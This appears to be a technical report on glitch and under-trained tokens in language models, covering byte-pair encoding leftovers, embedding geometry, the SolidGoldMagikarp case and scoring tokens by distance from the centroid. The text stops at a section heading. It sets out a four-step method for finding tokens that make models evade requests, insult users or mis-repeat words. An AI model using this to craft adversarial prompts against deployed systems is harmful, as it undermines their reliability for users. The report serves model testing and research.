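# Using the geometry of token embeddings to find prompts that make language models behave unusually

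## Tokens, embeddings and how the method was found

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that range from a single byte to a long string. For every token in its vocabulary, it stores a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model. If a token rarely or never occurs in the training data, training adjusts its vector much less, and the vector often ends up in an unusual position among the others. Anyone with access to the vectors can therefore rank all the tokens by how unusual their positions are and put the most unusual ones into prompts. Some of these tokens make the model evade a simple request, insult the user or repeat the wrong word.

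Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across this method in January 2023 while working on something else. Understanding what they did requires knowing how a model gets its vocabulary, what its embedding vectors are for, and a little geometry.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build it separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text than the model is trained on. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, attribute most of the problems described here to this separation. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts with a vocabulary of single characters (single bytes, in most current tokenizers),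 counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It then repeats the counting and merging for a set number of merges, which is the only thing the developer chooses.

Sennrich and colleagues print a toy program that learns from four words, each followed by an end-of-word mark: "low" (five occurrences), "lower" (two), "newest" (six) and "widest" (three). The pair e-s occurs nine times, as do two other pairs, but e-s comes up first, so the first new symbol is "es". The second merge makes "est", and the third attaches the end-of-word mark to it. The last seven of the ten merges produce, in order, "lo", "low", "ne", "new", the complete word "newest", the complete word "low", and "wi".

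After the tenth merge, five of the ten new symbols no longer occur in the text. Every "es" is now part of "est", every "est" has an end mark, every "lo" is part of "low", and every "ne" and "new" is part of "newest". Byte-pair encoding never deletes a symbol, so all five stay in the vocabulary.

The same thing happens at full scale. Sennrich and colleagues noted in passing that "safeguar" could become such a leftover if all its occurrences were merged into "safeguard". They found no such case when they tested their system, and said that undoing the merge would be an easy fix. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes these tokens as intermediate steps toward a more common token, and credits Bostrom and Durrett with observing a "dead zone" of them in 2020.

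How common are they? Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, count, for each token, the times it occurs by itself in a finished text ($F_1$) and the times that longer tokens built from it occur ($F_2$). The ratio $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$ is low when longer tokens swallow nearly every occurrence. A low ratio alone would also condemn useful pieces like "re" and "import", so they add a check on the neighbours. Very little can follow "includ" except "e", "es", "ed" and "ing", while almost anything can follow "re". Tokens with a low ratio and predictable neighbours on at least one side count as leftovers. By this measure about 10% of the tokens in some widely used tokenizers are leftovers, among them ' includ', ' delet' and ' tremend' in the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen models. (The space inside the quotation marks belongs to the token. Many tokenizers treat a word at the start of a line and the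 same word after a space as different items.)

The most important leftover token here is ' TheNitrome', in the vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is token 42,089, and the tokenizer created token 42,090, the username ' TheNitromeFan', directly after it. In the text the tokenizer was trained on, 'Fan' evidently followed ' TheNitrome' nearly every time, so once the longer token existed, the tokenizer almost never used the shorter one.

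In this case the complete username is a rare token too, which byte-pair encoding alone does not explain. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different collections of text. The tokenizer seems to have been trained on scraped web pages, including Reddit threads, logs from gaming platforms and the back ends of online shops, and OpenAI may have filtered out much of this text before training the model. They had no access to either collection and called the explanation possible and partial. Land and Bartolo could check the general idea on StarCoder2, a family of programming models whose tokenizer data is public. They traced several very long tokens to a single document that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be, and a group of Swiss German tokens to one file of answers for a word game. Repetition in a single file can therefore give a string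 its own token, even if the string hardly occurs in the model's training data.

### Input and output embeddings

A model uses vectors for tokens in two places. When it reads a token, it looks up that token's row in a matrix and passes the row to its first layer. This row is the token's input embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the matrix has 50,257 rows, one for each token, and 768 columns.

At the other end, the last layer produces a single vector $h$ that summarises the text so far. The model multiplies $h$ with a second vector for each token, the output embedding (many authors call it the unembedding), and the product is that token's score as the next token. If $v_k$ is the output embedding of token $k$, its probability is

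$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j \cdot h)}.$$

As a two-dimensional example, suppose $h$ is (2, 1) and three tokens have the output embeddings (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−2, −1). Their scores are 3, 2 and −5, which give probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.02%. A token whose output embedding points away from $h$ has almost no chance of appearing in the output.

In some models one matrix does both jobs, and the embeddings are then "tied". *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended this because it made the models of the time smaller and better at prediction. The reduction in size can be very large. The two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a small research model, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). The reduction matters less in models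 with several billion parameters, and developers now more often keep the matrices separate. GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models do not.

Ranking tokens by position requires knowing which design a model uses. Training moves input and output embeddings differently, so a rarely trained token ends up in a different place in each.

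### Norm, distance, centroid and clusters

The geometry needs only a handful of terms. Here are five invented tokens in a plane, two animals, two numbers and a string of junk:

| Token | Position | Norm | Distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' cat' | (3, 12) | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| ' dog' | (9, 12) | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| ' two' | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| ' six' | (9, 4) | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| ' zxq' | (6, 7) | 9.2 | 0.8 |

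The *norm* of a vector is its length, which is its distance from the origin (0, 0). The embedding of ' two' has norm $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$.

*Euclidean distance* is straight-line distance. From ' two' to ' six' it is 6, and from ' two' to ' dog' it is $\sqrt{6^2+8^2} = 10$.

*Cosine distance* ignores length and compares only directions. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or

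$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The Euclidean distance between the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 5, but their cosine distance is 0 because they point the same way. Vectors at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), have cosine distance 1, and opposite vectors have cosine distance 2. Ranking vectors by one measure instead of the other can completely change their order.

The *centroid* of a set of vectors is their average, which for the five tokens is (6, 7.8). The token nearest the centroid is ' zxq', while the token nearest the origin is ' two'. These can be different tokens when the set is not centered on the origin.

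*k-means clustering* sorts points into $k$ groups. The algorithm picks $k$ starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With $k = 2$ and starting centres at ' cat' and ' two', the animals form one group and the remaining tokens form the other. The centres move to (6, 12) and (6, 5), and no token then changes group. The centre (6, 5) is an average, and no token lies there. The nearest token is ' zxq', at distance 2, while the two numbers that give the group its meaning are 3.2 away. I chose the coordinates of these five points so that this would happen, but Rumbelow and Watkins found it repeatedly in a real vocabulary.

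### The discovery of January 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a way to compute prompts that push a model towards a chosen output while taking part in SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. The technique depends on tokens with related meanings having nearby embeddings. To check this, they ran k-means clustering on the input embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an independent open model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. Most of the clusters made sense. They also looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, which they expected to be a typical member of the cluster.

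Instead, the same few strings turned up in run after run: control characters, ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan' and 'cloneembedreportprint'. They were unrelated to the meaning of the clusters and rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the odd strings had the smallest norms and so lay nearest the origin, but this was wrong. They next guessed that many of them lay close to the centroid of all 50,257 tokens, which held for the smallest GPT-2 and for GPT-J. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, their technical follow-up, reports that in the largest GPT-2 the odd strings are instead about as far from the centroid as any token gets.

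The researchers found little about the strings in web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It treated ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as the word "distribute". Requests to repeat other strings from the list produced evasions, unrelated words and, from one GPT-3 model, insults.

Rumbelow and Watkins identified an odd group of strings by looking at the positions of their embeddings in GPT-2 and GPT-J, without prompting either model. The claim that these strings make models misbehave rests on different evidence. The striking examples came from ChatGPT and GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI had not published, so nobody outside OpenAI could check where ' SolidGoldMagikarp' lay inside the models that mishandled it. Only a shared vocabulary connected these models to GPT-2 and GPT-J.

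To close part of this gap, Rumbelow and Watkins went back to the open models. They showed each model three examples of strings copied correctly, then asked it to copy a fourth string. They used 85 tokens they had already classed as anomalous and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
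|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings, which serve as a control, look at least as strange as ' SolidGoldMagikarp', but the models copied nearly all of them, presumably because the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar pieces. An unfamiliar spelling is therefore not enough to cause the failure. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a token's position in embedding space, because the 85 tokens were not a random sample of tokens near the centroid.

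### Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

Researchers use "glitch token" in two senses. Land and Bartolo's abstract applies it to tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from training. For their own work they prefer "under-trained", and they reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear signs of never occurring in the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, define a glitch token by how the model handles it. They ask the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and they classify it as a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks.

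In their opening example of the behavioural sense, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 talked about curry when asked about "TheNitrome". Adding a space after "The" changed the tokens, and the model then correctly described Nitrome, a game studio.

From here on, this report calls a token under-trained if it occurred rarely or never in the training data, and a glitch token if it makes a model fail or behave strangely when it appears in a prompt. The two groups overlap heavily, but a token can belong to just one of them. For example, GPT-2 XL copied half of the anomalous tokens without trouble. Conversely, Land and Bartolo found that AI21's model Jamba gives a probability of about one in a hundred million to the marker that opens a text, even when the prompt calls for it. The marker's embedding shows that it was plainly present in training. The model received it as input but never had to produce it.

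Whether either label applies to a string depends on the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models use the same tokenizer. They attribute the difference to training data, since GPT-J's is probably less similar to the text used to build the tokenizer.

The behavioural label also depends on how hard the test is. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on repeating, spelling and counting with every token in their vocabularies. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.86% and 19.50% of its tokens. Land and Bartolo typically confirm 0.1% to 1%. They prompt only the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings, which limits their count, and they test only whether the model can produce the token. Language models have difficulty counting letters even in common words, and 15% to 29%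 of the glitch tokens in *GlitchPatch* cause failures only on the counting task. Failures also vary with model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fails on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version on 15,878, although they share a vocabulary. A large share of these failures probably has little to do with rare training data.

Tang and colleagues also state that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite forum posts for this and ran no tests on either model. One of the posts is a bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. Their results on the ten open models are much better evidence that glitch tokens still exist.

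### The steps of the task

What Rumbelow and Watkins did by accident, a tester can do on purpose in four steps.

1. **Score.** Compute a number for every token from its embedding alone, such as its distance from the centroid. This is the token's geometric score.
2. **Search.** Collect the tokens with extreme scores, or the neighbours of tokens already known to be odd. These are candidate tokens. Some have to go at once, because they hold only part of a character or because the tokenizer never produces them from ordinary text.
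3. **Prompt.** Put each candidate into a request with a known right answer, most simply a request to repeat it.
4. **Judge.** Compare the answer with the right one and decide whether the failure is abnormal for that model.

A candidate counts as a glitch token only after verification, which consists of prompting the model and judging its output. Scoring and searching require the model's weights, so a tester working on a closed model has to take candidates from an open model with the same tokenizer. Rumbelow and Watkins did this when they tried strings from GPT-2 on ChatGPT.

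## Why rarely trained tokens end up in unusual positions

Training consists of many small steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text and, at every place in it, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that place is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the token that actually came next and $p_c$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss is near zero when $p_c$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_c$ falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to a vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the vector a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far.

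If a token never occurs in the training text, the model never receives it as input, so its input embedding never affects the loss. Its output embedding affects the loss at every position, because the model always gives the token some probability and the token is never the correct one. Of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 99, including ' TheNitrome' and ' TheNitromeFan', never occur in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the model's training text.

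### Input embeddings shrink or stay where they started

At each training step, the model looks up only the rows of the input embedding matrix that belong to tokens in the batch. Changing any other row would not change the loss, so the gradient for that row is zero. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) derives this for any model with input and output embedding matrices, whatever layers lie between them. In its formula, the rate at which a token's input embedding changes is a sum over the training sequences that contain the token, so the rate is zero if no sequence contains it.

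Many developers also use weight decay, which multiplies the model's weights at every step by a number slightly below one to keep them small. In the most common version that number is $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. An absent token has no gradient to counteract the shrinking, so after $T$ steps its input embedding is

$$e(T) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T e(0).$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the multiplier is $0.99997^{100{,}000}$, so about 5% of the initial length remains. The length halves roughly every 23,000 steps. Training runs lower the learning rate as they go, which weakens the effect. If $\eta$ falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero, about 22% remains.

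Weight decay changes only the length of an embedding vector. A token that never appears in training keeps its random initial direction, so it can be identified by its norm but not by its direction. If a token appears once every 10,000 steps, its embedding loses about a quarter of its length between appearances, and the gradient can restore that length each time the token appears.

All of this depends on whether the developers applied decay to the embeddings, which they often fail to document. Land and Bartolo got the details for some open models from the people who trained them:

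| Model | Decay on input embeddings | Norm of absent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1.7 | Yes | Near zero |
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Only on rows in use at that step | Low, but not near zero |
| OLMo v1 | None | Not near zero |

In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, an absent token's row is never used, so it never decays. It keeps its initial norm, which is usually small, and Land and Bartolo found that a low norm was still a good sign of under-training in these models. For OLMo v1, they would have had to rely on the output embeddings instead.

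### Output embeddings all get the same push

With $v_k$ for the output embedding of token $k$ and $h$ for the last layer's vector, as before, the loss at one place is

$$L = -v_c \cdot h + \log \sum_j \exp(v_j \cdot h).$$

If $k$ is not the right answer, $v_k$ appears only in the second term, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j \cdot h)}\, h = p_k h.$$

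For the correct token, the first term also contributes $-h$, so the total is $-(1 - p_c)h$. Each step therefore pulls the correct token's output embedding towards $h$ and pushes every other token's output embedding away from $h$, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to that other token.

In the earlier example, $h$ is (2, 1) and the tokens at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−2, −1) have probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.02%. If the first token is the right answer and the learning rate is 0.1, far higher than in practice, the first token moves to about (1.05, 1.03) and the second to about (0.95, −0.03). The third hardly moves because its probability was close to zero.

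An absent token only ever gets pushes. Leaving decay aside, its output embedding after $T$ steps of plain gradient descent is

$$v_k(T) = v_k(0) - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k(t)\, h(t).$$

The vectors $h(t)$ vary from place to place, but if they share a component, it adds up over many steps while the differences largely cancel. All absent tokens then drift in roughly the same direction, opposite to the mean of $h$, and this drift can eventually outweigh the random differences they started with. The drift slows as $p_k$ approaches zero, which is why these embeddings do not grow without bound.

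The corresponding formula in Yao and Xu has two parts, an average over the examples in which the token is the right answer and an average over all examples. Only the second part remains for an absent token. Land and Bartolo describe the same movement away from the mean output vector, crediting Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021). Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that the model learns a constant vector, present in $h$ in every context, against which it can line up the tokens it should never produce.

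At each position in the training text, the updates to the output embeddings sum to zero, because the correct token's update is equal and opposite to the total of the others. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the centroid of the output embeddings where it began, while the absent tokens would move away from it. Most developers use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately, so the updates no longer have to sum to zero and the whole vocabulary can drift. The loss doesn't prevent this drift, because moving every output embedding by the same vector changes every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

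The best evidence that both mechanisms operate in a real model comes from OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. Land and Bartolo compared its embeddings with the number of times each token occurs in the first pass through that data. The norms of the input embeddings and the positions of the output embeddings both correlated strongly with the counts, across ten orders of magnitude. This fits the derivations, in which there is no sharp break between tokens that never occur and tokens that rarely do. A token that occurs a few times gets a few pulls and many pushes, so it ends up close to the tokens that got no pulls.

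### What tying does

When the input and output embeddings are tied, each row of the shared matrix receives the sum of an input gradient and an output gradient. If a token never appears in the training data, its input gradient is zero, so its row receives only the output gradient. This gradient keeps pushing the row towards a position that gives the token a very low score, so the row may not end up near the origin, even with weight decay.

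An early commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post made this argument about GPT-2. The commenter thought the odd clusters were a by-product of tying and predicted that they would not appear in GPT-3, which the commenter understood to have separate matrices. GPT-J counts against this prediction because it also has separate matrices, yet the odd strings still lay close to the centroid of its input embeddings. Tying can explain the positions in GPT-2 but not in GPT-J, where the obvious explanation is the lack of any input gradient.

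The reply also described two ways for a model to keep a token's score low. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector $b$ to the last layer's output just before it computes the scores, so part of each token's score, $v_k \cdot b$, is the same in every context. The model can make that part very negative and keep the rest of the embedding small, or it can give the token a long embedding pointing against a direction that is always present in $h$. A plot of GPT-2's rarest tokens showed some with tiny norms and others with large ones. This may be why the odd strings are close to the centroid in the smallest GPT-2 and far from it in the largest, but the plot doesn't confirm this.

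Tying also changes where ordinary tokens lie. The output gradient reaches every row at every step, while the input gradient reaches only the rows in the batch, so one would expect the shared matrix to look more like output embeddings. Guha (2026) found this pattern when comparing dozens of open models in *Representational Capacity*. For each model, he computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of input embeddings, then used the mean plus two standard deviations to measure how similar unrelated tokens are. The models fell into two groups, one below 0.1 and the other above 0.2, and nearly all the models in the higher group tie their embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

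| Model | Embeddings | Dimensions | Mean + 2 SD of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Tied | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3 8B | Separate | 4,096 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Separate | 2,048 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tied | 5,376 | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Separate | 2,880 | 0.281 |

Most models in the higher group are small, but the Qwen3 rows are evidence that having fewer dimensions isn't the cause. Qwen3 30B-A3B has fewer dimensions than Qwen3 4B, yet its embeddings are much less alike. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B are exceptions to the pattern, and Guha leaves the cause of the split open. The models also differ in many other ways, so training the same model twice, once with tying and once without, would be a better test.

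If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the squared length of the centroid equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs. In most models with separate matrices, this average is close to zero, so the centroid is close to the origin. The models in Guha's higher group typically have averages between 0.1 and 0.9, so their centroids are between 0.32 and 0.95 from the origin. In these models, a token can be near the centroid without having an unusually small norm, like the tokens Rumbelow and Watkins found.

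Guha also found that in models with separate input and output matrices, a token's input embedding is largely at right angles to its output embedding. So a tester who finds a token in an unusual position in one matrix can't assume it is in the corresponding position in the other.

### Why one token can be nearest to many cluster centres

None of this yet explains why Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same strings next to the centres of unrelated clusters. Part of the answer is an identity about averages. For any point $x$ and tokens $e_1, \dots, e_n$ with centroid $\mu$,

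$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - e_i\|^2 = \|x - \mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|e_i - \mu\|^2.$$

This follows from writing $x - e_i$ as $(x - \mu) + (\mu - e_i)$ and expanding the square. The cross terms vanish because the average of $\mu - e_i$ is zero. The last term on the right is the variance of the vocabulary and doesn't depend on $x$, so the token closest to the centroid also has the smallest mean squared distance to all the tokens.

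The variance of the five invented tokens from the previous section is 20.16. The squared distance from ' zxq' to the centroid is 0.64, so its mean squared distance to all five tokens is 20.16 + 0.64 = 20.8. For ' two', the mean is 43.6. ' zxq' is the nearest neighbour of all four other tokens, including ' cat', which is 5.8 from ' zxq' and 6 from ' dog'.

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Hubs are common in high-dimensional data, whether or not the data comes from a language model. For example, one music retrieval system kept returning Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter" as a match for other recordings. Being a hub is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a token is under-trained.

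Cluster centres make the effect stronger, because a centre is an average and its members can all be far from it. Suppose that each member of a cluster in 768 dimensions differs from the centre by 0.1 in every coordinate, which puts it about 2.8 away. If the centre differs from the centroid of the vocabulary in only ten coordinates, by 0.5 in each, a token at the centroid is only 1.6 from the centre, closer than any member. This happens whenever a centre is closer to the centroid than to its own members, which can easily be true of many clusters at once. The token at the centroid can belong to only one of them, so for all the others the nearest token is from outside the cluster, as Rumbelow and Watkins saw.

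The explanation has three limits. First, the identity concerns an average over the whole vocabulary, so the token closest to the centroid need not be the nearest neighbour of any particular token. If ' dog' moves from (9, 12) to (5, 12), it becomes the nearest neighbour of ' cat', although ' zxq' is still closest to the centroid. Second, the identity holds for squared Euclidean distance but not for cosine distance. Under cosine distance, a short vector near the centroid can point in any direction and need not be close to anything. Third, the explanation applies only if the odd tokens are near the centroid. In the largest GPT-2 they are not, and the identity then implies that their mean squared distance to the other tokens is unusually large.

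### The Interior Conjecture

The position of these tokens in the middle of the embeddings might also explain why models fail to repeat them. Soon after the discovery, a reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post proposed what he called the Interior Conjecture, that the unrepeatable tokens lie inside the convex hull of the other tokens' embeddings. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

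If the conjecture is true of a model's output embeddings, the failure follows in a few lines. A point $v_0$ inside the hull is a weighted average of the others,

$$v_0 = a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_n v_n,$$

with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Multiplying by $h$ gives

$$v_0 \cdot h = a_1 (v_1 \cdot h) + \dots + a_n (v_n \cdot h).$$

The token's score is a weighted average of other tokens' scores, so in any context it can't exceed the highest of them. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token will therefore never produce this one, except perhaps in a tie. If the model samples at random instead, it can produce the token, but with a probability of at most 50%.

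The five invented positions can be treated as output embeddings. ' zxq', at (6, 7), is inside the rectangle formed by the other four, and is their average with weights of 3/16 for each animal and 5/16 for each number. If $h$ is (1, 1), ' cat' scores 15, ' dog' 21, ' two' 7, ' six' 13 and ' zxq' 13. No choice of $h$ puts ' zxq' alone at the top.

The proof assumes that a token's score is exactly $v_k \cdot h$. Some models add a separate number, called a bias, to each token's score. A bias of 10 would raise ' zxq' to 23, the highest score. GPT-2's fixed vector $b$ doesn't invalidate the proof, because it is part of $h$.

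The hull of 50,257 points in 4,096 dimensions couldn't be computed, so the conjecture was tested by sampling 3 million random directions and recording which of GPT-J's token embeddings scored highest in each. A token inside the hull can never score highest. Of all the tokens, 510 (1%) never did, but among the 133 that Rumbelow and Watkins had listed as truly weird, 85 (64%) never did, including ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. In a control that replaced the embeddings with random vectors, every vector scored highest at least 16 times.

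The association is striking, but it doesn't show that the 85 tokens are inside the hull. Trained embeddings vary in length, unlike random vectors in thousands of dimensions, which have nearly the same length. A short vector can be a corner of the hull and still win so rarely that 3 million draws miss it. The list of non-winners also gives reason for doubt, because it contains 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks that GPT-J can generally write without difficulty.

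GPT-J was also an awkward choice of model. The proof applies only to output embeddings, but the experiment treated the token embeddings as both input and output embeddings, which are separate in GPT-J. Land and Bartolo add that GPT-J's final layer includes a bias, so even a token inside the hull could score highest.

GPT-2, which has tied embeddings and no such bias, provides an informal counterexample. Another reader ran an automated search for small changes to a paragraph that would make GPT-2 continue with a chosen token, and got ' SolidGoldMagikarp' with a probability above 99%, whereas a token inside the hull can't exceed 50%. The search mostly succeeded by inserting ' SolidGoldMagikarp' into the paragraph wherever it could, so GPT-2 was repeating the string, which ChatGPT could not do.

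Demeter, Kimmel and Downey described the geometric point before the conjecture was made, in *Stolen Probability* (2020), and found evidence of it in small language models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call a token unargmaxable if no $h$ can give it the highest score. A computer can determine whether such an $h$ exists by checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, without constructing the hull. They tested 150 public language and translation models and found unargmaxable tokens in only 13. These tokens were very infrequent, which fits the idea that rarely trained tokens are the most likely to end up inside the hull.

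The failures could happen even if no token is inside the hull. The most straightforward way for a model to repeat a token is to make $h$ point along that token's own output embedding. For ' zxq' this means $h = (6, 7)$, which gives ' zxq' a score of 85 and ' dog' a score of 138, so the model writes ' dog'. This failure requires only one other token with a longer embedding in a similar direction, which is a weaker condition than being inside the hull. It would also explain why ChatGPT consistently turned ' SolidGoldMagikarp' into one particular word, "distribute". A search of GPT-2 small for tokens that score lower than another token in this way found strings much like those on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. Some other direction of $h$ may still produce such a token, and a prompt with several examples of correct copying may be enough to find it.

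## Scoring and ranking tokens by position

Rarely trained tokens shrink towards the origin in some models and drift in a shared direction in others, so no single measure of position finds them in every model. To look for them, a tester loads the embedding matrices, checks whether they are tied, removes the tokens that a prompt can't test, computes a geometric score for each remaining token and keeps the lowest-scoring share, which Land and Bartolo set at 2%. None of these steps requires running the model. Choosing the score is the hardest part, because a bad choice can put words like "It" and "There" at the top of the list.

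### Loading the matrices and filtering the vocabulary

The embedding matrices are a small part of a large model's files. For *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) needed only 4.9 gigabytes of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which they requested from the server without downloading the rest. The configuration file normally records whether the matrices are tied. If the final layer has a bias, as it does in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, the output embeddings determine only part of each token's chance of being produced, so this is also worth checking.

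An embedding matrix often has more rows than the tokenizer has tokens, because developers round the row count up to a convenient multiple. GPT-J has 143 of these padding rows and Qwen3.8-27B has 243. No text corresponds to them, so they can't be candidates, but they are worth keeping because they show what a row looks like when the model has never received its token as input.

The next group of tokens hold only part of a character. Computers store most text as UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. For example, "é" takes two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. Byte-level tokenizers have a token for every byte value, and merges can create tokens that hold two of the three bytes of a Chinese character. A tester can't write such a token into a prompt as ordinary text.

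Many tokenizers include thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 would begin two-byte codes for characters that already have one-byte codes, and F5 to FF would begin codes for characters beyond the Unicode range.

A token is unreachable if the tokenizer never produces it from text. To test for this, Land and Bartolo convert each token to its string, tokenize the string and check whether the same token comes back. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, for example, have one token for the letter "A" and another for the byte that encodes it, and the tokenizer only uses the first. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that fail the test, and their embeddings show they are clearly untrained.

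Failing the test doesn't prove that a token is untrained. OLMo's tokenizer has more than 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many of them occur in the training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a software library. Bugs can also cause failures. Gemma's tokens for HTML tags failed the test at first, and Google released a fix after hearing about the problem.

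Land and Bartolo separately list special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. Developers add these by hand and often leave some unused so that others can give them a meaning later.

Filtering can remove many of the top-ranked tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins print the 19 tokens nearest to GPT-J's centroid, and ten of them appear only as the symbol for an unreadable character. Their indices in GPT-2's vocabulary show that all ten are among the thirteen bytes that cannot occur in valid UTF-8.

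### Distance to the centroid

The score that led to the discovery is the Euclidean distance between a token's embedding $e_i$ and the centroid $\mu$ of the vocabulary:

$$d_i = \|e_i - \mu\|, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j.$$

It needs no information beyond the matrix itself, but a tester can't know in advance which end of the ranking to read. Rumbelow and Watkins give these distances:

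| Model | Token | Its distance | Mean distance | Nearest token | Farthest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ' TheNitrome' | 1.54 | 3.39 | 1.53 | 5.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | ' TheNitrome' | 3.32 | 1.84 | 1.10 | 3.34 |
| GPT-J | ' SolidGoldMagikarp' | 0.063 | 1.003 | 0.062 | 1.31 |

Of the 50,257 tokens, ' TheNitrome' is the 14th nearest to the centroid in GPT-2 small and the 15th farthest in GPT-2 XL, although the two models have the same developer and tokenizer. A tester who took the nearest tokens in GPT-2 XL because this had worked in GPT-2 small would collect "'re", ' It', "'m", ' That' and ' There'. The farthest tokens in GPT-2 small are a mixture of word endings like 'theless' and 'enegger' and web-shop strings like 'soDeliveryDate'.

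The order may reverse because the models were initialised differently. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the odd tokens stay close to their initial embeddings because the models rarely or never encounter them in training. If so, different initialisations would leave these tokens in different places.

This fits GPT-J well. Its input and output embedding matrices are separate, so only weight decay can change the input embedding of a token absent from the training data. The 19 tokens nearest the centroid all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0636 from it. We would expect such a narrow band from untrained random vectors, which in 4,096 dimensions typically differ in length by only about 1%. The position of ' SolidGoldMagikarp' within the band is even better evidence, because it lies between the bytes FE and F5, which can't occur in valid text. By this measure, GPT-J had learned no more about ' SolidGoldMagikarp'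 than about a byte that could not have appeared in its training text.

Initialisation alone can't explain the distances in GPT-2, because the output gradient moves every row of a tied embedding matrix. The published distances come only from the finished models. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed examining copies saved during training, which would show when the odd tokens moved and how far.

They also wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token hard to repeat, because the odd tokens in GPT-2 XL are far from the centroid and it repeated about twice as many of them as the other two models did. But the three models also differ in size, training data and weight tying, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of distance.

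### Distance from known unused tokens

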